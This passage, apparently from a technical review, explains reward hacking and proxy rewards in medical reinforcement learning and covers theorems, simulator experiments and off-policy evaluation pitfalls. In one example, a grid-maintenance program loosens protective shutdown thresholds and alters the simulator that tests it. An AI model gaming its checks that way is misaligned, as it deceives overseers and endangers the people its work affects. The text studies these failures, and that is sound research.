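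where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under each reward. If no such pair of policies exists, improving one reward can never make the other worse. Their main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the present step. If the available policies include all random ones, two rewards can avoid conflict only when they rank every policy identically, or when one of them gives every policy the same value. So a proxy that is safe in this sense is either the true reward in disguise or useless.

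A small example shows why random choice has this effect. Suppose three policies score 0, 5 and 10 on the proxy and 0, 8 and 10 on the true objective, so both scores put them in the same order. If a hospital assigns 60% of its patients at random to the best policy and the other 40% to the worst, the average is 6 on both scores. This mix scores higher than the middle policy on the proxy (6 against 5) but lower on the true objective (6 against 8). The theorem holds even when the only policies considered are close to the best, or nearly deterministic.

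The result is less severe when there is only a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones. There is then always some proxy that differs from the true reward but never conflicts with it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts any two of the rooms never reverses the owner's ranking, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. In examples like this one, leaving things out is harmless as long as everything omitted, taken together, matters no more than any single thing that remains. For a survival reward, this would mean that survival matters at least as much as everything a survivor might lose, taken together. Some patients would accept that, but the reward would still not be safe, because treatments change the probabilities of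 outcomes, and a policy can raise the chance of survival by one percentage point while raising the chance of severe disability by thirty.

The theorem is a weaker warning about practice than it sounds, because it covers every possible conflict, including ones that no learning method would run into. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They suggest using a learned reward to produce candidate policies, which someone should then validate before use.

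*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analyses proxy rewards with missing terms. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, always wants more of each, and has limited resources to divide among them, but the proxy counts only some of these attributes. Under certain conditions, including diminishing returns, optimising any such fixed proxy eventually leaves the person worse off, with no limit to how much worse.

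For example, a ward might divide 100 hours of staff time between organ support ($x$) and rehabilitation ($y$). The true objective is $\ln x + \ln y$, but the proxy counts only organ support.

| Organ support | Rehabilitation | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 90 hours | 6.80 |
| 50 hours | 50 hours | 7.82 |
| 99 hours | 1 hour | 4.60 |
| 99.99 hours | 0.01 hours | 0.00 |

Starting from the first row, optimising the proxy improves the outcome until the hours are equal. After that, every further gain on the proxy makes the outcome worse, and the loss grows without limit as rehabilitation approaches zero. Real losses are limited, so how bad the outcome gets depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. The harm also depends on the attributes competing. If restoring a patient's blood flow protects the brain as well as the kidneys, a reward that measures only the kidneys may do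 little damage.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the standard of Skalse and colleagues too strict for real proxies. Designers choose a measure because it correlates with the goal in the situations they know, so the paper defines a proxy relative to a *base policy*, such as current practice. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that occur under the base policy, is $r$, with $r$ above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The arrhythmia drugs are a clear case by this definition, because leaving the extra beats alone would have saved lives.

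### Insulin for a simulated patient

The best-known medical experiments on reward hacking use a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In this disease, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The simulator's virtual patients eat meals and wear slightly inaccurate glucose monitors. Every five minutes, the policy sets the insulin dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the body over time. Too much can cause a *hypoglycaemic* episode, in which glucose falls so low that the patient may lose consciousness.

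Pan and colleagues used this simulator and three other settings: road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, and the video game with the plane. For each setting, they wrote a true reward and one or more faulty proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained policies on the proxy alone and scored them on both rewards. They repeated this with neural networks of very different sizes to test whether more capable policies would exploit a faulty reward more.

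In the diabetes experiment, the proxy was a medical measure of glucose risk. The true reward was the patient's expected cost for insulin and hospital visits, because someone short of money may prefer the cheapest plan to the safest. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. At those prices, a visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

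Many doctors would call this good treatment at a high price. It counts as reward hacking only because the experiment treats cost as the true objective. That label is fair for a patient who cannot afford insulin and starts to ration it, but probably not for an insured patient. The experiment shows that pursuing one aim harder can sacrifice another, but not which aim should have come first.

The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases it fell suddenly, with a change in behaviour after no sign of it in smaller networks. In the clearest case, the policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway, and the proxy for short journeys is average speed. Small networks merge, but large ones stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway need not slow down, and the stopped car never finishes its journey. Giving the policy finer control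 over the car's acceleration also lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy about the same. In most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated even when reward hacking occurred, so a good correlation is only weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

Laidlaw and colleagues later repeated the traffic, pandemic and diabetes experiments, but swapped the two rewards in the diabetes one, so that the true reward measured the patient's health and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The danger is obvious, since the easiest way to save on insulin is to give less of it. The proxy and the health measure were positively correlated under the base policy, which scored −72,600 on the health measure. But a policy trained on the proxy scored −599,000, about eight times worse, while one trained directly on the health measure scored −43,400. These simulator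 scores don't translate directly into complications or deaths, but such a large drop leaves little doubt that the proxy-trained policy would be dangerous.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to produce a catastrophe. They call a reward *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, as a reward for survival does. An objective of imitating doctors' actions would not be consequentialist.

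Their argument has three main premises: the designer fixes the reward before the system learns about its environment, the reward only approximates what the designer wants, and the system then learns the environment well enough to find the policy that maximises the reward. They define catastrophe using two reference points. One is a policy chosen with no knowledge, like that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable system that pursues an arbitrary goal and rearranges the world to suit that goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two.

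The theorem gives the least information $I$, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true objective if the result is to stay above the threshold:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2 \frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the safety threshold and $q$ is a slightly raised figure for the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. The term $1/p$ appears because any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the reward has to identify about $1/p$ of them for one to be attainable.

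Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which nobody could specify. Their estimates are rough, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bracket is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or each one is extremely hard to bring about.

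The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one doesn't help to predict any other. This is false in medicine, where someone who knows how a patient feels about losing the use of the left hand can guess a good deal about how they feel about losing the use of the right. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays large if each group is as hard to attain as its members. For a patient in intensive care, the important groups are broad, such as survival without severe disability, and some are readily attainable. With the same $v$ and $q$ as before and an attainability of one half, the bound is under five bits.

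The argument also assumes that uninformed behaviour is harmless, which is false in medicine because random doses of a vasopressor can harm patients. The theorem therefore gives little reason to fear catastrophe from a policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations. It is more relevant to systems that can act on the world in many ways. Marklund and colleagues describe a program that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that runs the tests.

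The argument implies that the danger comes from the system's skill rather than its clumsiness, so a designer with a faulty reward should limit how hard the system optimises it. A further theorem supports this by showing that, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy optimised to some limited degree does better than an uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in every case. The theorem does not show how to find that degree. Marklund and colleagues also consider updating the reward as people see what the system does, which would drop the assumption that the reward is fixed.

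### Staying close to a trusted policy

The most developed way to limit optimisation is to penalise a new policy for departing from a base policy that people already trust. A correlated proxy fails when optimisation leads to situations that were rare under the base policy, such as cars parked indefinitely on a ramp. If the new policy mostly stays in familiar situations, the proxy's correlation with the true reward should mostly hold.

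Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let $J$ be the true value of a policy, $\tilde J$ its value under the proxy, $\pi_0$ the base policy, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

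$\chi^2$ ("chi-squared") measures how far the new policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often each state and action occurs under the new policy by how often it occurred under the base policy, averaging this ratio over everything the new policy does, and subtracting 1. It is zero if nothing changes. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a condition that made up 0.1% of the old records, that condition alone adds about 10 to $\chi^2$.

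The proof divides the proxy into a part that varies with the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. If the proxy is rescaled to a variance of 1, the remainder has a variance of $1 - r^2$. A new policy can increase the proxy through the remainder only by changing which situations occur, and the square root in the formula is the upper limit on this gain. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from an increase in the true reward.

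For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 0.25, the true value must rise by at least $(0.4 - 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, this lower bound falls to −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out harm.

Language model training usually penalises only differences in actions, comparing at each step what the new policy would do with what the trusted policy would do in the same state. This penalty is easy to calculate, but it misses small changes that accumulate. A policy that saves money by giving slightly less insulin every five minutes is almost identical to the trusted one at each decision. If each reduction raised glucose by an extra 0.5 milligrams per decilitre and nothing corrected it, the patient's glucose would be 144 milligrams per decilitre higher after a day of 288 decisions, far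 outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited would detect this, because such high glucose was rare under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty from a broad family of action penalties can guarantee an improvement.

Their simulations compare the two approaches. The numbers are true rewards, so higher is better, and the diabetes and traffic figures are in thousands. Both penalties use the chi-squared measure.

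| Policy | Diabetes | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Penalty on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| Penalty on visited states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In diabetes, the action penalty only brought the policy back to about the level of the base policy, while the penalty on visited states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In traffic, however, the action penalty did well.

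The comparison makes every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the table shows each one at its best strength, and finding that strength requires the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength of $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but to use it a hospital would need to estimate $r$, perhaps by asking clinicians to judge a sample of past decisions.

Penalising visited states is also harder to do with hospital records. Laidlaw and colleagues run the new policy in the simulator and train a second network to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's. The penalty grows with the network's confidence in telling them apart. In a hospital, nobody can observe which states a new policy would lead to without using it on patients. The offline methods that keep a policy close to recorded actions help with missing data, but do not guarantee protection against a faulty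 reward. The risk from small changes may be lower in sepsis than in diabetes, because the changes have only eighteen decisions over which to accumulate, compared with 288 a day.

Keeping the new policy close to the base policy limits how much it can improve. In the pandemic column, training on the true reward brought a large improvement, but the penalty on visited states and actions achieved only 11% of it, and the best variant that Laidlaw and colleagues tried achieved 21%. Under their theorem, a policy that improves the penalised score will be no worse than the base policy, so it is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only if the base policy already is. The guarantee does not cover treatments that never occur under the base policy.

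In the two-treatment example, cautious care saves more patients. A policy that always gives it has a $\chi^2$ of 1 at a hospital where clinicians already give it at half of all reviews, and 99 at a hospital where they give it at only one review in a hundred. The penalty depends on the square root of $\chi^2$, so it is about ten times as large at the second hospital, even though the change would save more lives there.

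## Estimated policy value and real benefit to patients

Before using a learned policy, a hospital would need to know whether patients would do better under it than under their doctors. Researchers almost always answer this with off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from old records. They usually score the records with the same reward they used in training, so the evaluation can show that the policy earns little reward but not that the reward is wrong.

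The blood-pressure bonus in the two-treatment example would pass such a test. With a bonus of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a perfectly accurate evaluation would show a gain of 0.13 from switching to aggressive care, although fewer patients would survive. The researchers would discover the harm only if they also evaluated survival.

Real evaluations are far from perfectly accurate, and their errors can favour a new policy even when the reward is sound.

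### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Researchers first estimate the behaviour policy $b$, usually with a model that predicts the clinicians' choice in each state. For every recorded decision, they divide the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would choose that treatment by the probability that the clinicians would. They multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight, and then take a weighted average of the returns:

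$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here are three invented patients with two decisions each. The return is 100 for survival and 0 for death. In each pair of probabilities, the new policy's comes first and the clinicians' second.

| Patient | First decision | Second decision | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 100 |
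| 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 100 |

Two of the three survived, so the clinicians' figure is 66.7. The estimate for the new policy is $(800 + 0 + 50)/9 = 94.4$. If the first patient had died, it would have been 5.6. (An older version of the method divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight. It is correct on average over many samples, but here it gives a survival rate of 283%.)

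The *effective sample size* measures how far a few patients dominate the estimate:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{81}{64.5} \approx 1.26.$$

These three patients provide about as much information as 1.26 equally weighted ones.

Long stays make the problem worse, because every decision multiplies the weight again. If the new policy is deterministic, a single disagreement with the clinicians reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose clinicians agree with the policy at 70% of reviews, independently each time. Only about 16 patients in 10,000 would match it through all 18 reviews of a three-day stay, and the estimate would depend entirely on them.

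### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* does without the weights and learns the action values of the new policy, which stays fixed throughout. Researchers start with any guess at $Q$. For each recorded step, in which a patient in state $s$ received treatment $a$, earned reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$, they calculate a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a').$$

They then fit a model, usually a neural network, that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$. They use the fitted model as the new $Q$, recalculate the targets, and repeat until the values settle. The policy's estimated value is the average of $Q$ over the patients' first states, using the treatments the policy would choose there.

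Unlike the target in Q-learning, this one has no maximum over actions, because the aim is to evaluate one policy, not to find a better one. Suppose an unstable patient received aggressive care and stayed unstable, and the new policy always gives cautious care. The target for that step is $\gamma Q(\text{unstable}, \text{cautious})$, which the model estimates from other patients who received cautious care. This patient's record is therefore useful even if her doctors never gave cautious care, whereas importance sampling would discard it.

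The method's weakness is that the model must be accurate for the treatments the new policy prefers, and the records may contain few examples of them. The model then extrapolates, and the final estimate does not show that it has done so.

*Doubly robust* methods combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat Q(s_i,\pi) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

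where $\hat Q(s_i,\pi)$ is the model's value for the treatment the new policy would choose. The second term uses the weights to correct the model's errors. The estimate is correct on average if either the model or the weights are correct. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimator and treating any disagreement between them as a result in its own right. Agreement is less informative, because the estimators share the same records, state description and reward.

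Some studies skip these methods and report the learning algorithm's own estimate of its policy's value. That figure tends to be too high because the algorithm selects the treatment with the highest estimate in each state, and the highest estimate is often an overestimate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that, across about 450 training runs using Korean stroke records, these direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

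In 2024, Zhiyao Luo and colleagues reported more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. How well the reinforcement learning algorithms appeared to perform varied considerably with the evaluation method and how the problem was set up. Under some combinations, choosing treatments at random scored better than a learned policy.

### A stroke policy and its vanishing advantage

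Rhee's retrospective study shows in detail how an apparent improvement can disappear. It concerns drugs that prevent further clots after an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The data come from a registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 large South Korean hospitals. The main analysis uses the 44,894 patients with complete data who were admitted after guidelines changed in April 2018.

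The model has two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, each with six options. The options combine antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, or leave them out. The outcome is the modified Rankin Scale at three months, which grades disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard terminal reward is minus the grade divided by 6, with a further 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for a grade of 0 or 1.

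Rhee first compared five families of learning algorithm on 116,215 admissions from the wider registry, and none showed an improvement over the doctors. One family did worse. Rhee then took a single version of conservative Q-learning to the 44,894 more recent patients and changed the reward. The project used 14 rewards in all, although Rhee did not test every reward with every algorithm. These are the most important results from fitted Q-evaluation:

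| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus predicted disability | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
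| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year minus its prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

Early deterioration means a worsening of at least four points on a stroke severity scale within 72 hours. The predictions come from a model that uses 743 patient features but no treatments, and explains 70% of the variation in disability at three months. After the subtraction, the reward is positive if the patient does better than predicted and negative if the patient does worse.

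One grade of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so a gain of 0.0101 is only about 0.06 of a grade. Rhee takes a whole grade as the smallest difference that matters clinically. A researcher who had stopped at the second row could still have claimed a highly significant improvement. The p-values are probably too small, because they were calculated as if the 15 evaluation runs were independent, when the runs share most of their training data.

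### Severity carried by the reward

Rhee's explanation is that disability at three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Suppose two treatments are equally good. Half the patients have mild strokes, with an average grade of 1, and half have severe strokes, with an average grade of 4. Doctors give the intensive treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

Patients who receive the gentle treatment then average $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$, while the average for all patients is 2.5. If the evaluation doesn't separate mild from severe cases, a policy of giving everyone the gentle treatment seems to reduce disability by 0.9 of a grade, or 0.15 on Rhee's scale. Rhee calls this problem *reward-embedded confounding*. If the reward is instead predicted minus actual disability, the average reward is zero under both treatments and the apparent gain disappears.

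A reward that includes baseline severity is not wrong in itself. The prediction depends only on a patient's characteristics before treatment, so subtracting it changes the average return of every policy by the same amount and, as with potential-based shaping, leaves the true difference between two policies unchanged. If the estimated gain falls after the subtraction, either the evaluation had failed to account for severity or the new reward led the algorithm to learn a different policy. The first explanation is plausible here because the prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state only 421, so the predictions could contain information about prognosis that the state lacked.

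As Rhee defines them, the adjusted rewards in the three-month comparison include the subtraction but also leave out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for near-complete recovery. Dropping these terms can change which policy is truly better. The one-year comparison avoids this problem because both of its rewards score the final outcome by disability grade alone. The gain disappeared in that comparison too, which makes it the stronger evidence for Rhee's explanation.

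In a further test, Rhee subtracted the predicted disability but kept the raw penalty for early deterioration. The estimate fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065, with an interval entirely below zero. Anyone who made only this adjustment would have concluded that the policy was worse than the doctors. Subtracting the predicted deterioration as well raised the estimate to +0.0025. These swings suggest that the method cannot reliably determine even the direction of an effect this small.

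The usual check for unmeasured confounding did not raise an alarm. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the *E-value* in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed association. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.4. With the penalty for early deterioration, the stroke policy had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that no plausible hidden factor could explain the gain. Rhee argues that the check did not detect the problem because it concerns factors missing from the data, whereas the hospitals had recorded severity, which affected the estimate through the reward.

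Another, simpler reason to distrust this E-value is the way Rhee calculated it. E-values are calculated from risk ratios, so Rhee converted the difference in policy value into one with the formula $RR = \exp(|\text{gain}|/\text{standard error})$, which Rhee acknowledges is non-standard. The formula measures the precision of the estimate rather than the size of the effect, so more data would raise the E-value even if the gain stayed the same. With three different assumptions about the standard error, Rhee obtained E-values of 18, 36 and 302 for the same gain of 0.06 of a grade. The check may therefore be of little use for assessing unrecorded factors either.

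Importance sampling could not resolve the question because the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients and the largest weight was about $10^{15}$. Under the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the gain in question. After the subtraction, the two estimates differed by 0.007. Rhee counts this as agreement, but it is still twice the remaining gain.

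Two analyses without reinforcement learning support the conclusion that little or no benefit remains. Rhee trained separate models on patients who had and had not received statins to estimate the drugs' effect on disability. Subtracting predicted disability reduced this effect by 75%. In 32,583 patients, Rhee also found that none of the three treatments compared significantly reduced further ischaemic strokes, which these drugs are meant to prevent. That analysis is retrospective too, and doctors had given statins to 90% of patients, leaving few for comparison.

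Rhee acknowledges the study's limits. Subtracting the prediction may remove some real treatment benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, so the paper uses it as a diagnostic test, not a measure of benefit. The hospitals already follow guidelines closely, which leaves a policy little room to improve. Also, 98.3% of the state features are the same at both decisions, and the only clinical measurement that changes is missing for about 80% of patients, so the study provides little evidence about treatments that doctors adjust repeatedly. It has a single author, who works for the medical AI company JLK, and its data come from one registry, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

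### Information from the future

An evaluation can also go wrong before anyone has chosen a reward or an algorithm. Sepsis researchers usually pair the drugs given in each four-hour window with a summary of the patient's measurements from the same window. But the summary for noon to four o'clock is complete only at four o'clock, after the doctors have given the drugs.

Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 55 at noon. A doctor starts a high dose of vasopressor at half past twelve, and the pressure averages 75 over the window. The processed record shows a patient with a pressure of 75 who received a high dose, although the doctor chose that dose for a pressure of 55. The records labelled 55 would come mainly from patients whose pressure stayed low for the whole window. A policy trained on such data would learn what to do for patients who had already responded to treatment, but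 at the bedside it would have to choose a dose before the patient responded.

Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo examined this error in *Off by a beat* (2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that they checked, including their own earlier work. Policies with this flaw would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. If the test data are misaligned in the same way, the evaluation also includes information from the future, which inflates the policy's score.

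The remedy is to pair each action with the state from the window before it. In simulations based on clinical data, policies trained with the flaw neither raised nor lowered mortality, while corrected policies lowered it by 8–10%. Emory University's account does not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points. If 15% of patients would otherwise die, a relative reduction of 10% would save 1.5 patients per hundred, while a fall of ten percentage points would save ten. The simulations show that the error can matter a great deal, but they do not establish that a corrected policy would save this many patients in a hospital.

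### Decisions at irregular times

The correction also has a drawback. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. Nurses and doctors often reacted quickly to a glucose reading. When they raised the insulin rate after a high reading, the median delay was 14 minutes.

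If a high reading at 1 pm leads to more insulin at 1.14 pm, both events fall in the window from noon to 4 pm. The corrected method pairs the insulin with the glucose from before noon, so the high reading appears to come after the insulin, as though the insulin had caused it. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs. It was more common with longer windows because two events are more likely to fall in the same one. Events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window about 77% of the time and a four-hour window about 94% of the time. Shorter steps, which *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* favours, reduce the problem but do not remove it.

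Averaging also hides dangerous events. A glucose reading of 3 millimoles per litre is too low, but averaging it with a reading of 9 gives a normal 6. When staff change the insulin rate several times within a window, the processed data show a single decision at an average rate that perhaps nobody chose.

To measure the effect on learned policies, Frost and colleagues used the approved diabetes simulator from the reward-hacking experiments. They changed it so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A moderately good policy, standing in for a clinician, generated the training data. The team then prepared the data in four ways: with the original timing, with every held dose split into 10-minute decisions, and with averages over two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and tested the policies on six simulated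 patients not included in the training data.

For data with the original timing, they used a *semi-Markov* model, in which the discount depends on the time that has actually passed. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the discounted reward collected in the meantime, the learning target is

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s').$$

The two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded decisions, rather than copy them, did best with the original timing, where they outperformed the simulated clinician. When trained on four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician, with performance up to 60% lower than on the original data. Splitting doses into ten-minute decisions reduced performance less. It probably still did so because the policy was trained as if each dose could be corrected after ten minutes, when in use the dose might continue for two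 hours.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the failures. It was reasonably accurate for the original data and the ten-minute version, but for policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows it predicted 1.5 to 3 times the returns they achieved. This is a problem for Rhee's proposed checklist for clinical studies, which starts by requiring fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee reports that the original paper on the AI Clinician and two more recent, widely cited papers do not include it. If they had included it, using data in regular windows, the result might still have been far too optimistic.

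The simulation may exaggerate the harm. Its longest gap between decisions was two hours, so a four-hour window always combined several decisions. Clinicians may leave a stable patient's treatment unchanged for much longer. The simulated gaps were also unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas hospital staff return sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications may limit how far the results apply to hospitals. Still, the simulation made it possible to compare predictions with the policies' actual results, which studies of hospital records do not allow.

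### Policies tried on patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested a policy prospectively on people. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical records alone.

The prospective study closest to the treatments discussed here is a 2023 insulin-dosing trial by Guangyu Wang and colleagues. All 16 patients, who had type 2 diabetes and were in hospital, received doses based on the policy. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had a severe episode of low glucose. This is evidence that doctors could use the policy for a short time without obvious harm. The trial does not show that the policy was better than ordinary care, because it had no comparison group and glucose often improves in hospital patients once staff start adjusting their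 insulin. Glucose is also a surrogate outcome, and the trial was too small and short to measure complications or deaths.

Another of the three studies tested a policy for controlling a brain stimulator in four people with Parkinson's disease. The policy adjusted stimulation strength during clinic visits and controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation, using less energy. The third was a pilot feasibility study of a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

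The most prominent recent study in sepsis is OVISS, published by Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2025. It examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. In records from several groups of American hospitals, patients whose treatment was similar to what the policy recommended had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). Mortality matters to patients, and analysing it separately tests the policy better than the training reward alone. But nobody assigned patients to the policy, so those whose treatment matched it may have differed from the others in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

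The reward in OVISS subtracted 20 points for death and added 1 point for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose, according to *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret AI studies. *ABC’S of AI* warns that repeated small rewards can add up and influence the policy too much. Before discounting, 20 dose reductions would cancel out a death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure by a different route, which allows doctors to lower the norepinephrine dose. The reward therefore favours early vasopressin whether or not patients live longer.

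*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a retrospective study of records from several hospitals, describes its policy as a source of hypotheses and calls for prospective trials. Like that study, the ventilation studies by Yousuf and colleagues, Chang and Kuo, and Yu and colleagues did not assign any real patients to a policy.

Zhao's evidence ladder sets out what researchers need to establish before and after a hospital adopts a policy. Here are its six rungs, with a question that each would raise for a sepsis policy:

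| Rung | Question for a sepsis policy |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Did doctors have the information in the state when they chose the dose? |
| Identification | Did similar patients receive different doses for reasons the records capture? |
| Estimation | How much reward would the policy earn, and how uncertain is the estimate? |
| Stress testing | Does the advantage survive a different reward, hospital or group of patients? |
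| Prospective study | Do patients do better when doctors have the policy's advice? |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last as staff, patients and treatments change? |

A high score on one rung does not make up for a failure on a lower one. A policy trained on misaligned windows fails at the formulation rung, so a narrow confidence interval at the estimation rung is worthless. Rhee stress-tested the stroke policy by changing the reward, and the policy failed these tests.

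Prospective studies vary in what they can show. In a *silent trial*, the policy runs on live hospital data, but nobody treating the patients sees its recommendations. Such a trial would quickly expose a policy that needs future information, because at noon the measurements from noon to four do not yet exist. It would also show how often the policy recommends something doctors consider dangerous. It cannot show whether following the recommendations helps, since the patients still receive ordinary care.

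When doctors see the advice, they may accept it, change it, delay it or ignore it. The hospital is then testing the joint policy of the doctors and the program, which can differ greatly from the policy the researchers evaluated on records. If doctors accept the advice only when they already agree with it, even an excellent policy will have little effect. Zhao therefore asks researchers to record overrides and response times.

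The most reliable way to find out whether the advice improves survival is to randomly assign patients or hospitals to care with or without it and count the deaths. If patients are randomised individually, a trial needs about 8,500 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 13.5%. The need for so many patients helps explain why early trials measure glucose or symptoms instead of deaths.

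When decisions are frequent and carry little risk, a *micro-randomised trial* can estimate their immediate effect with far fewer people. A program randomises each person many times, for example by deciding by chance each afternoon whether to suggest a walk. Researchers then compare the hours after a suggestion with the hours after none. Zhao notes that these trials often measure a short-term change in behaviour, which leaves open whether health improves. The design would also be hard to justify for vasopressors.

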